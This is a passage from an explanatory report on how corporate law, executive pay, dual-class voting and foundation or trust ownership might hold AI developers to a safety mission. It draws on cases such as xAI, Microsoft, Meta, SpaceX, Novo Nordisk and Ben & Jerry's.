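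The legislature repealed those requirements in 2020. A company now becomes a PBC through an ordinary charter amendment, according to the online casebook H2O, and it can stop being one the same way. The board proposes the amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. The repeal made the form more attractive to companies that were afraid of being stuck with it. But the board and a bare majority can now end the commitment whenever they agree to, unless the founders have written a higher threshold into the charter.

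### A takeover bid under both kinds of law

Suppose the board of an AI company has decided to sell it for cash, and two buyers have the money. One is a rival that offers $60 billion and plans to dismiss the safety team. The other offers $54 billion and will sign a contract to keep the team and its testing programme for ten years.

In an ordinary company, the directors have to accept the rival's $60 billion offer, even if they believe the rival would endanger millions of people. They aren't entitled to give away $6 billion of the shareholders' money to prevent that danger. In a public-benefit corporation (PBC), the directors may weigh the danger against the price and choose the lower offer. The statute gives them a defence that Revlon's board didn't have when it tried to help its creditors.

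Their defence protects them only in court. Shareholders ordinarily have to approve a merger, and those who would rather have the extra $6 billion can vote it down and elect new directors. The PBC board may also take the higher offer, saying that it balanced the competing interests and the extra money outweighed the rest. It is hard to imagine a judge finding that nobody of sound judgment would approve that decision.

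A PBC should also have a better case than craigslist for using a poison pill to protect its mission, since the mission is one of the company's legal purposes. But the statute doesn't mention takeovers, and a judge might still suspect directors of protecting their own jobs. If the bidder wins a majority of the votes despite the pill, it can install its own board and then remove the public benefit from the charter. The mission is safe in the long run only if someone who supports it controls enough votes to prevent this.

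### Who becomes a PBC, and what they report

The evidence on how PBCs behave is thin. The law professors Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon studied early investments in PBCs and concluded in 2021 that ordinary venture capital firms were funding them, despite worries that investors would avoid such companies. These firms may accept some sacrifice for the sake of the mission, or they may not expect to have to make any.

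Reporting was poor, at least in the early years. In 2015 another law professor, Haskell Murray, looked for the annual reports that several states require their benefit corporations to publish. Fewer than one in ten of the companies he checked had complied, which suggests that nobody was enforcing the requirement. Most of the companies were probably small, and many may not have known about the rule, so this isn't a guide to how a large company with a legal department would behave.

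A few PBCs had sold shares to the public before Anthropic did. Lemonade, an insurer that gives some leftover premiums to charities, listed in 2020. Warby Parker, which sells glasses and gives a pair away for every pair sold, listed in 2021. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, was already listed when it became a PBC. Its shareholders approved the change in January 2021 with about 99% of the votes cast, a few months after Delaware lowered the majority required for such a change.

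These three companies show that a public-benefit corporation can survive on the stock market, and Veeva's vote shows that investors don't necessarily object to the form. They are much weaker evidence about a company with a dangerous product. Veeva's stated benefits are making the industries it serves more productive and creating good jobs, which a successful software company would do anyway. Warby Parker's donations cost money, but they also help sell glasses. None of the three has had to choose in public between its mission and a large part of its value.

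Comparing the performance of PBCs with that of other companies wouldn't reveal much about the effect of the legal form either. Founders who already care about a social purpose are the most likely to choose it, so their companies would probably behave differently whatever their charters contained.

### How xAI gave up the status

xAI, the AI developer that Elon Musk founded in 2023, is the most relevant example of a company giving up public-benefit status. The Decoder reported that it incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada's rules looked stricter than Delaware's because, according to The Decoder, they required a yearly outside assessment of the company's impact and a published report.

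xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. It made no announcement, and the change became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. In the meantime, Fortune (2025) was still naming xAI and Anthropic as AI companies that had chosen to become PBCs. If journalists covering the subject didn't notice for a year that a leading AI developer had given up its public commitment, the yearly report can't have been doing much to hold the company to account.

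The company is now SpaceXAI, the AI division of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Over the 2025 holidays, users of its chatbot, Grok, generated huge numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. *Grok Creator SpaceXAI Sues Minnesota AG to Stop Ban on Nudification* (Pearl, 2026) cites an estimate that 23,000 of the images depicted children. In July 2026 the company sued Minnesota's attorney general over the state's ban on nudification tools, though it said it did not dispute the state's interest in prohibiting the spread of the images.

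Nothing indicates that a benefit corporation would have built Grok differently, so the change of status shouldn't be blamed for this. Even if xAI had been a benefit corporation under a statute like Delaware's, the people in the images couldn't have sued it for failing to consider their interests. They would have had to rely on laws against the images themselves, such as the one xAI is fighting.

### Permission without pressure

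Defenders of the PBC say that it lets directors lawfully choose restraint and give their real reasons for a costly precaution, rather than invent a commercial one. This matters most for harms the company would never have to pay for, where the commercial argument is weakest. Investors know about the mission when they buy shares, so they have less reason to complain later that the board spent their money on it.

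Critics answer that permission has little effect on directors who don't want to use it. The outsiders the public-benefit form is meant to protect can't enforce it, and the board decides what to measure. *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, Jones's essay on OpenAI, describes the form as an agreement among investors to sacrifice "an indefinite measure of profit" as long as the company's survival isn't at stake. Jones doubts that the agreement will hold when capital is scarce, because the company will then need investors more than they need it, and they can insist on better terms.

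Jones argues from a general view of human selfishness and a single case, and he admits that one case can't answer the question. His point about capital is still persuasive, because a frontier AI company needs to raise enormous sums repeatedly. According to Fortune, Sam Altman conceded in 2025 that it would "maybe be easier" for OpenAI to raise money as a "fully normal company". But OpenAI's nonprofit was also going to keep control of the new PBC, so investors may have worried more about that than about the balancing duty.

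Whether the critics or the defenders of PBC status are right depends on how often fear of a shareholder lawsuit was stopping directors from being careful. The Delaware cases suggest that directors had little reason for that fear, except during a sale. If so, the critics are right about most day-to-day decisions, and a PBC whose leaders want to release a dangerous model faces hardly any more legal resistance than an ordinary company would. The defenders have a much better case when leaders want to hold back and a bidder or an angry investor is trying to stop them. A PBC's charter can also impose stronger limits than the statute does, for instance by requiring outside audits or making the mission harder to remove.

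### Would a mandatory safety committee help?

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that unusual company structures had not solved ordinary board problems such as conflicts of interest. They want states to change their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board safety committee made up of three independent directors, all with expertise in AI safety.

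Fan and Nguyen base their safety committee on the audit committee, which oversees a listed company's accounts. The safety committee would keep up with the risks of AI, using experts from inside and outside the company. It would recommend safety rules to the full board, require regular audits and set up a way to hold managers to the rules. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost startups money they would rather spend on their AI models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

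Blue Bell's directors heard too little about food safety partly because nobody was specifically responsible for asking about it, a weakness the proposal would address. A committee with its own experts would be less likely to overlook a bad test result, and managers would find it harder to withhold one from the board.

But Fan and Nguyen don't give the committee the power to stop a release. It would advise a board that shareholders elect, and Fan and Nguyen describe its task in terms of AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation". A committee that took this literally could ignore any harm from a disaster that the company would never pay for. An audit committee also has accounting standards and professional auditors to apply them, whereas AI developers still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe.

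Boeing's experience is a limited warning about safety committees. Its committee had the expertise and met often, but a panel still came off an aircraft in flight. Nobody knows how many other failures it prevented. The committee's records helped the directors in court, because a board that receives regular safety reports is hard to accuse of bad faith. A compulsory committee could therefore make directors better informed about danger while making them less likely to be held liable for it.

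A state law would also bind only companies incorporated in that state. xAI chose Nevada, and a Delaware company that disliked the committee could ask its shareholders to approve reincorporating elsewhere. Unless many states acted together, the rule would apply mainly to developers willing to accept it. Congress could prevent this by making the committee a federal requirement, as it did with independent audit committees for listed companies after the Enron scandal.

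## Can pay and voting rights be designed to reward patience?

Company law mostly leaves boards and executives free to spend money on safety, so whether they do depends largely on what their pay rewards and who can remove them. Boards can make executives wait longer for their pay, and founders can set voting rights so that impatient shareholders have less power.

### How the timing of pay changes a decision

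Shares give an executive a stake in the company's future only until the executive can sell them. A board can extend that time by setting later vesting dates or adding a holding period, which bars the executive from selling for some years after the shares vest. A clawback lets the company take back pay if bad news arrives later. Debt-like pay, such as a pension the company owes the executive, is a fixed sum that doesn't grow when the share price rises but may be lost if the company goes bankrupt.

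Suppose a chief executive can release a product early. This would raise the share price by 8% at once but carries a 10% chance of an accident within four years that would bankrupt the company, and investors can't see that risk. On average the release makes the company worth 2.8% less (0.9 × 1.08 = 0.972), so patient shareholders would want to wait. The table shows the executive's own expected gain or loss under different kinds of pay, ignoring discounting.

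| The executive's pay | Expected result of releasing early |
|---|---|
| $20m of shares, sold straight after the release | +$1.60m |
| $20m of shares, held for four years | −$0.56m |
| $20m of shares, held for four years, and a $1m cash bonus for the early release | +$0.44m |
| $20m of shares, held for four years, and a $1m bonus that the company claws back after an accident | +$0.34m |
| $10m of shares, held for four years, a $10m pension, and a $1m bonus with the clawback | −$0.38m |

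The holding period makes the executive want to wait, but a fairly small bonus is enough to reverse that. The clawback hardly matters, because nine times out of ten the executive keeps the bonus. The pension has a much larger effect because the executive would lose all of it in a bankruptcy and it gains nothing from a higher share price. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found in 2015 that American banks whose chief executives held more of this debt-like pay relative to their shares before the 2008 crisis were less likely to fail and performed better during it.

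American stock exchanges have required listed companies to have a clawback policy since 2023, but the rule applies only when a company has to correct its accounts. Under this rule, an executive whose product kills people can keep the bonus if the company reported its profits accurately.

### What executives do when their shares vest

An executive who privately expects bad results may both sell shares and cut investment, so comparing executives who sell with those who don't isn't enough to show that one causes the other. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) looked instead at when chief executives' shares and options were due to vest. Boards usually fix those dates years ahead, so they are unlikely to reflect news from the quarter in which the vesting occurs. The sample covered 26,724 quarters at American companies, with pay data from 2006 to 2010.

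When more of a chief executive's equity vested in a quarter, the executive sold more shares and the company's investment grew more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity was associated with a fall in investment growth of 0.2% of the company's assets a year, which is about $1.8 million at the median company and 11% of the average investment rate. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in the same quarter, and chief executives' share sales clustered just after that guidance was announced.

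The cuts were modest, perhaps because chief executives still had a lot to lose. On average, they had $785,000 of equity vesting in a quarter and about $5.7 million vesting later.

The lost projects may have been bad ones, as in Jensen's account. But Edmans and colleagues found none of the improvement in operating costs or sales growth that they would have expected from a general drive for efficiency. The link was also generally weaker under younger chief executives, who have longer careers to protect, and at companies with more large shareholders. These tests are indirect, and nobody could observe what the lost projects would have earned.

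According to Sautner, some companies cut investment when a change in accounting rules led them to let options vest early. He also summarises research by Edmans, Fang and Huang, who found that companies bought back more shares and made more acquisitions when their chief executive's equity was vesting, and that their shares did worse in the long run after such deals. The long-run finding is valuable because, as *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) points out, even after showing that pay caused an action, it is hard to prove that the action destroyed long-term value.

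### Do companies do better with longer-term pay?

Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, studied 808 shareholder proposals made at American companies between 1997 and 2012 that asked boards to rely more on long-term pay. Most failed badly, but a few votes were very close, such as one at the telecoms company Lucent, where the proposal passed with 50.1%. A company where such a proposal gets 50.1% should be much like one where it gets 49.9%, so any later difference between them probably comes from the result of the vote.

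Shares rose by 1.14% more on the day of the meeting if the proposal narrowly passed. Profits dipped slightly at first, though not by a statistically significant amount. Two to four years later, profits were higher, and the return on assets was up by 0.9 percentage points. The companies also spent more on research and scored better on their treatment of employees and the environment.

Only 65 of the votes fell within five percentage points of the threshold, and only 19 within two and a half, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The proposals also weren't binding. Long-term pay rose after they passed, but investors may partly have been welcoming the news that shareholders could outvote management. The results may not apply to companies without activist shareholders.

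The companies then produced more patents in fields that were new to them, and a larger share of their patents were either great successes or failures. Flammer and Bansal treat this as a benefit, and for most companies it is, but it may not be for a company with a dangerous technology. An AI developer whose executives think ten years ahead may build a more powerful model sooner, and nothing in these results suggests it would also test the model for longer.

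### Bank executives and the 2008 crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, many politicians blamed bankers' bonuses for encouraging reckless lending. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested this on 95 American banks and other lenders in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. If short-term pay was the problem, banks whose chief executives had more of their wealth in the bank's shares should have done better in the crisis.

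Banks whose chief executives had more to gain from a rising share price did no better in the financial crisis, and by some measures did worse. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount a chief executive stood to gain from a 1% rise in the share price was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. Larger cash bonuses were not reliably linked to poor results. The median chief executive held shares and options worth eight times a year's pay and did not sell out as the crisis approached. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that bank chiefs took risks they mistakenly believed shareholders would welcome.

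Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, found that the five top executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, made money overall from 2000 until the collapse, while shareholders who held on throughout lost most of theirs. Commentators had often cited the banks as proof that pay was not to blame, because the chief executives of both lost more than $900 million on paper as their shares fell from the peak. But since 2000 the top five had already taken out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman, mostly by selling shares. Neither bank took back any of the bonuses it had paid for years of record profits. After subtracting what their holdings had been worth in 2000, the Bear Stearns team came out more than $650 million ahead and the Lehman team more than $400 million ahead.

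Both banks already made executives wait five years before selling most of their share awards. But executives who had worked there for decades could sell another year's awards every year, so the wait did little to lengthen their horizons. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore recommend tighter limits on selling, along with clawbacks and "bonus banks", which hold back part of each bonus in case later results are poor. Lloyd Blankfein, then the head of Goldman Sachs, proposed in 2009 that senior executives keep most of their shares at least until they retire.

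Bhagat and Bolton (2011) present both positions and quote Fahlenbrach and Stulz's conclusion that chief executives' incentives "cannot be blamed for the credit crisis". That conclusion is too strong, because an executive who has banked half a billion dollars can gamble with another billion more comfortably than someone who has banked nothing. But Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't foresee the collapse, and that having an incentive to take excessive risks doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. Their evidence also comes from only two banks.

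The comparison across banks has its own weakness. Risky lending was very profitable until 2007, so it may have raised the value of chief executives' shareholdings at the banks that took the most risk. Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for each bank's share performance in 2006, but not for the whole boom.

Still, their result gives reason to doubt that share ownership makes executives careful. Shares make an executive care about shareholders, and a bank's shareholders keep the profits of a successful gamble while depositors, lenders and taxpayers bear much of the cost of a failed one. The shareholders of an AI company would be in a similar position if an accident did more damage than the company could pay for.

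### Paying executives for security at Microsoft

A board can also pay executives directly for safety by tying part of their bonus to it. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that the share of S&P 500 companies linking pay to broader social and environmental goals rose from 12% in 2004 to 37% in 2013. The practice was more common in industries with high emissions, such as mining and oil. They also found that companies that adopted it became more focused on the long term and rose in value.

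Microsoft's pay scheme is closer to the case of a dangerous technology because it concerns rare failures that mostly hurt people outside the company. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into senior American officials' email accounts, which Microsoft hosted. A federal review board concluded the following spring that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. In May 2024, the company announced that part of its top executives' pay would depend on progress on security.

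In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress how the company would tie top executives' bonuses to cybersecurity. From July, one third of the individual-performance portion of each bonus would depend only on cybersecurity, with the board's pay committee judging each executive's performance. For the year then ending, the committee would simply take cybersecurity into account.

The chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the committee to reduce his cash bonus for that first year, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it came in shares. If the new formula had applied that year, a third of the full $10.7 million would have been less than 5% of his pay.

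Nadella's pay rose again in 2025, to $96.5 million. In a letter to shareholders quoted by Windows Central, the pay committee praised him and his team for driving growth through "innovation, security, and quality". In July 2025, weeks after the scheme's first full year ended, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations, including the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in 2026. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the fall to weaker revenue from Xbox, the company's games business.

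One bad breach doesn't prove that the scheme failed, since much of the software was written long before it began and nobody knows how many attacks better security prevented. The scheme may also have worked by showing managers what the chief executive cared about, regardless of the amounts involved. But it doesn't look like a strong financial incentive. A company can measure games revenue to the dollar every quarter, but its directors have to rate security using their own judgment, and they are rating colleagues they chose.

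### Losses that pay cannot reach

Through a pay plan, executives can lose only what the company has given or promised them. If an executive owns $20 million of shares and a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that destroys the company, the executive's expected loss is $20,000. A $50,000 bonus for the release would outweigh that loss, even if the accident would also kill thousands of people.

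The threat is even weaker when a company pays for harm long after the decisions that caused it. By the time DuPont had to pay for C8, most of its directors from 1984 had retired or died. A holding period long enough to affect them would have had to continue through retirement and bind the heirs of those who had died.

Bonuses and clawbacks give executives no added reason to avoid a catastrophe that would leave nobody to collect the money. The company might no longer exist, the courts might not be working, and money might hardly matter. Executives would still have every personal reason to avoid dying in such a disaster.

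The board would therefore have to reward executives for what they do long before a catastrophe, such as reporting near misses or delaying a release when a test goes badly. Such a bonus could at least offset the money an executive loses by waiting. But it would work only if the board knew which warnings matter, and at BP's refineries the safety figures improved while the danger of an explosion remained. A bonus for having few incidents might also encourage staff to hide them.

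### Founders with extra votes

Dual-class shares remove the threat of dismissal but leave the founder's wealth exposed to the share price. In a common version, the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, so a founder needs only one-eleventh of the shares, about 9%, to have half the votes. That is enough to refuse a takeover or ignore an activist investor, but the founder bears only about 9 cents of every dollar that a bad decision costs shareholders.

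Dual-class share structures have become common among technology companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares. Among all companies that listed, the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Under Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its own listing, a company owned by its seven co-founders would hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

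Ritter also found that shares in dual-class technology companies listed since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. But only founders whose companies are in great demand can insist on keeping control, so the dual-class companies might have done just as well with equal votes. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder runs out of good ideas.

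Longer studies suggest that the advantage fades. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that investors valued dual-class companies more highly than similar single-class ones at listing, but that the premium tended to disappear within six to nine years. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found that as dual-class companies aged, their profit margins, innovation and productivity also declined relative to those of other companies. A founder's special knowledge goes out of date, and founders who sell shares while keeping their votes have less and less of their own money at stake.

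Many institutional investors therefore ask for a sunset clause, which turns the founder's shares into ordinary ones after a fixed period, often seven years, or when the founder dies, leaves or sells most of their holding. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared companies that had been listed for at least seven years and found that those with permanent dual-class shares traded at a significant discount to those with sunset clauses. The clause may not explain the difference, because companies choose whether to have one and better-run companies may be more willing to accept it.

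All this evidence concerns companies' value to shareholders, and a sunset clause that is good for shareholders might not be good for safety. If an AI developer listed with a seven-year clause, control would pass to ordinary investors on a fixed date, possibly when its models were far more dangerous than when the company listed. A founder who had been holding back a risky product could lose the power to do so, while seven years might be far too long to leave a reckless founder in control.

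### Staggered boards and votes for loyal shareholders

A staggered board gives directors time without giving anyone permanent control. Shareholders usually elect a third of the directors each year, so a hostile bidder has to win two annual elections to gain a majority. Together with a poison pill, a staggered board can hold off a takeover for more than a year.

Economists disagree about whether staggered boards benefit shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2005 that companies with staggered boards were worth less. Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies over time and reported in 2017 that value tended to rise after a company staggered its board, especially where research or long customer relationships mattered. Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon then found no consistent effect. Staggered boards probably help some companies and protect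 bad managers at others.

France tried to reward patient shareholders with a 2014 law that doubles the votes of anyone who has held registered shares in a listed company for two years. The law is named after Florange, the town where the steelmaker ArcelorMittal closed its blast furnaces. Companies can opt out with two-thirds of the votes at a shareholder meeting, and many did, including the bank BNP Paribas and the cosmetics company L'Oréal.

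The carmaker Renault also proposed to opt out. The French state, which owned 15% of the company, wanted the double votes, so it bought nearly 5% more in April 2015, shortly before the meeting. The proposal got a majority but not the two-thirds it needed. The law was meant to encourage patience, but it gave the state a reason to buy shares it had always planned to sell, and did sell in 2017.

Loyalty votes also reward people for how long they have held their shares, which is weak evidence of what they want the company to do next. The holders who gain most are families, founders and governments that were never going to sell. They may care about jobs in Lorraine or keeping control of the company, and only sometimes about public safety. DuPont's longest-standing shareholders would have earned double votes while it was polluting the river.

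### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13% of the company but has about 61% of its votes. That control has let him be very patient. Meta's virtual-reality division lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024, and he kept funding it even after the company's shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022. A chief executive without it would probably have had to stop or would have lost the job.

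Zuckerberg's votes also protect him from shareholders who want more caution. Year after year, most outside shareholders have supported proposals to end the dual-class structure, but his votes have defeated them. In 2024, investors proposed that Meta set targets for child safety and report on them each year. The sponsors say the proposal won a majority of the votes that management didn't control, but it also failed.

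According to internal messages quoted in a lawsuit by the state of Massachusetts, Meta's photo-sharing app, Instagram, had suspended camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and several executives wanted to make the ban permanent because of the possible harm to girls' mental health. Mark Zuckerberg overruled them in 2020, writing that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. Meta replies that it prohibits filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery. Pressure from shareholders can't explain Zuckerberg's decision, because no shareholder could have removed him for making the ban permanent.

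Few companies plan as far ahead as SpaceX, where Elon Musk had about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes by 2025. The company stayed private for more than two decades while it developed reusable rockets, and Musk told staff in 2013 that the stock market's short-term swings would get in the way of reaching Mars.

That horizon seems to have made SpaceX hurry. A 2023 Reuters investigation documented at least 600 injuries that the company had not publicly reported. In 2022, its site in Brownsville, Texas, had 4.8 injuries per 100 workers, against an industry average of 0.8. Current and former employees told Reuters that Musk's urgency about Mars was one reason for the haste. Someone who believes that the future of humanity depends on a project will see every month of delay as harmful, even without pressure to meet quarterly profit targets. An AI developer's founders could think the same way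 about being first to build a powerful model.

In December 2020, SpaceX asked the FAA for permission to exceed the legal limit on risk to the public during a test flight of its Starship rocket. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. The rocket exploded on landing without hurting anyone. Other shareholders didn't have the votes to discipline Musk for this, but the FAA could refuse to license the next flight, and it made SpaceX investigate and change its procedures before approving that flight.

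## Can a foundation or trust hold a company to its mission against its investors?

A founder's control ends when the founder dies or sells, and the heirs may want the money. Some founders have therefore given their controlling shares to a foundation or trust, which can hold them indefinitely. Many successful companies have had such an owner for decades, but very few of those owners have had to give up large profits for a mission at outside investors' expense. The independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to put its mission ahead of profit and ended up in court against the company's owner.

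### Companies that belong to foundations

Economists use the term "industrial foundation" for a foundation that owns a business. As Thomsen (2018) explains in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, the founder gives it the company's shares and can never take them back. The foundation's board usually chooses its own new members. It uses the shares to appoint the company's directors, and it spends the dividends on the purposes in its charter, such as research or education. Most charters also require it to preserve the company.

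These foundations are most common in Denmark, where Thomsen estimates that their companies account for 5% of employment but half of research and development and 70% of the stock market's value. A Danish government agency checks that each foundation obeys the law and its charter. The agency can replace a foundation's board but rarely does, and it has no say in ordinary business decisions.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic, although outside investors own most of the shares. The foundation spends its share of the profits on medical research and on scientific, humanitarian and social causes. In the United States, the Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes in the chocolate company and uses its dividends to run a school for children from poor families. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable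 foundation owns about 94% of the equity but has no control rights, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes, according to Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The founder's descendants hold the remaining votes, and Bosch has no outside investors.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies changed managers less often than others, borrowed less and survived longer. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015) puts their lifespan at five times that of other companies. In theory these companies should have done badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets rich when the company does well, and no bidder can buy the company and dismiss poor managers.

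Survival is weak evidence of good management, though. Founders can only give away companies that have already succeeded, and a foundation chartered to preserve a company may keep it going when another owner would have sold it.

The evidence on profits is mixed. Thomsen describes a study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, which found lower returns on assets and slower sales growth than at other companies. Large foundation-owned companies earned more than other large companies, but small ones earned less than their peers. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* compared foundation-owned companies with similar family firms and found more cautious financing and somewhat weak financial performance. Thomsen accepts that cause and effect are hard to establish, because foundations hardly ever sell their companies and researchers can therefore seldom observe the same company under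 two kinds of owner.

Foundations have also paid for some of this research. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund their project. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records a further grant to Thomsen of about a million kroner. The funding doesn't make the findings wrong, but it would be good to see researchers without such support replicate them.

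### Have these owners had to choose between mission and profit?

Fried and Reiter think that little can be learned from Hershey and Novo Nordisk about the conflict an AI company might face. Hershey's trust supports a school, so it wants the chocolate business to make as much money as possible, as do the other shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs dividends for its research grants. In 2025 it used its power to make the company more competitive, which supports their view. The foundation's chair thought that Novo Nordisk's directors had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market for obesity drugs. Seven of them left, including the company's chair, who was replaced by the foundation's chair.

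Hershey's trustees faced a conflict in 2002, but they put the trust's finances first. They wanted to sell the company and spread the trust's investments, and the chewing gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to halt the sale, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

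Foundation ownership has not reliably protected outsiders either. A US Senate investigation found in 2021 that Novo Nordisk and a rival, Sanofi, had repeatedly matched each other's increases in the list price of insulin. In 2019, German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for lax supervision because it had supplied engine controls whose software helped diesel cars from Volkswagen and other carmakers exceed pollution limits. Bosch faced no pressure from a share price or hedge funds, and its owners were about as patient as owners can be, but having patient owners did not make anyone responsible for checking what customers did with the software.

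### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it famous for progressive causes as well as ice cream. By 1999 its share price had fallen by almost half from its peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board to get the deal.

The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and the nine independent directors chose their own colleagues and successors. They had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity, and they controlled the company's charitable giving. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations, so the independent directors could object to a decision but couldn't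 direct the staff.

For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever then backed down.

The public conflict was about Israel. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, including in Israeli settlements in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. A year later, Ben & Jerry's announced that those sales were inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

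The announcement added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted this against the board's wishes, and the directors publicly disowned it. The promise was also hard to keep, because Israeli law bars companies from discriminating between customers by location. Ben & Jerry's therefore probably couldn't leave the settlements without leaving Israel altogether.

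Unilever took much of the blame. At least six American states with laws against boycotts of Israel ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued, and US senators called for an investigation. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by permanently giving him the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the settlements, with the rights to its Hebrew and Arabic branding.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever for giving away a brand that they were supposed to protect. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, at a cost later set at $2 million a year for at least ten years. It also promised $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever then rejected her choices, and an arbitrator upheld its first refusal.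 The directors sued again in November 2024, also alleging that Unilever had blocked their public statements about Israel. Unilever denied their claims. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying the trustees were resisting an audit.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including past service, which forced out Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Magnum has reportedly said it will appoint a new independent chair, who will then choose other directors. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes,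 and their lawsuit was still open in May. If they lose, it will mean the owner could always have removed them by rewriting the bylaws.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people, like the Ben & Jerry's directors, who don't answer to investors but can override them for the sake of a company's mission. Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because a company that needs money will wear them down. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. A board can measure profit and pay managers for it, but nobody can write a bonus formula for justice or the benefit of humanity. Guardians therefore have no incentive to pursue the mission well, and nobody can dismiss them for doing it badly.

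Guardians may hurt investors and also defeat their own aim, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end Zinger's sales in the settlements, but he went from holding a temporary licence to owning the business. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI nonprofit board's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023. They favour letting a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians, as Anthropic does.

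The paper identifies only three companies with guardians of this kind, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, so nobody can estimate how often such arrangements fail. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before it broke down in public. Fried discloses that he has given expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to a dispute the paper covers.

Some of the damage they describe may have had other causes. They note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but Unilever also published disappointing results that week. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of shares, less than a thousandth of what Unilever was worth. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but by then his bid for the drug company GSK's consumer health business had also failed.

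Whether the directors went beyond their mission is also debatable. Fried and Reiter say that the historical mission covered matters such as sustainability and charity, and that the company's articles described it as "nonpartisan". But the articles also included the aim to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", which directors could sincerely have read as covering the settlements. This makes it harder to accuse them of abusing their position, but it supports Fried and Reiter's broader complaint that a vague mission lets guardians do almost anything.

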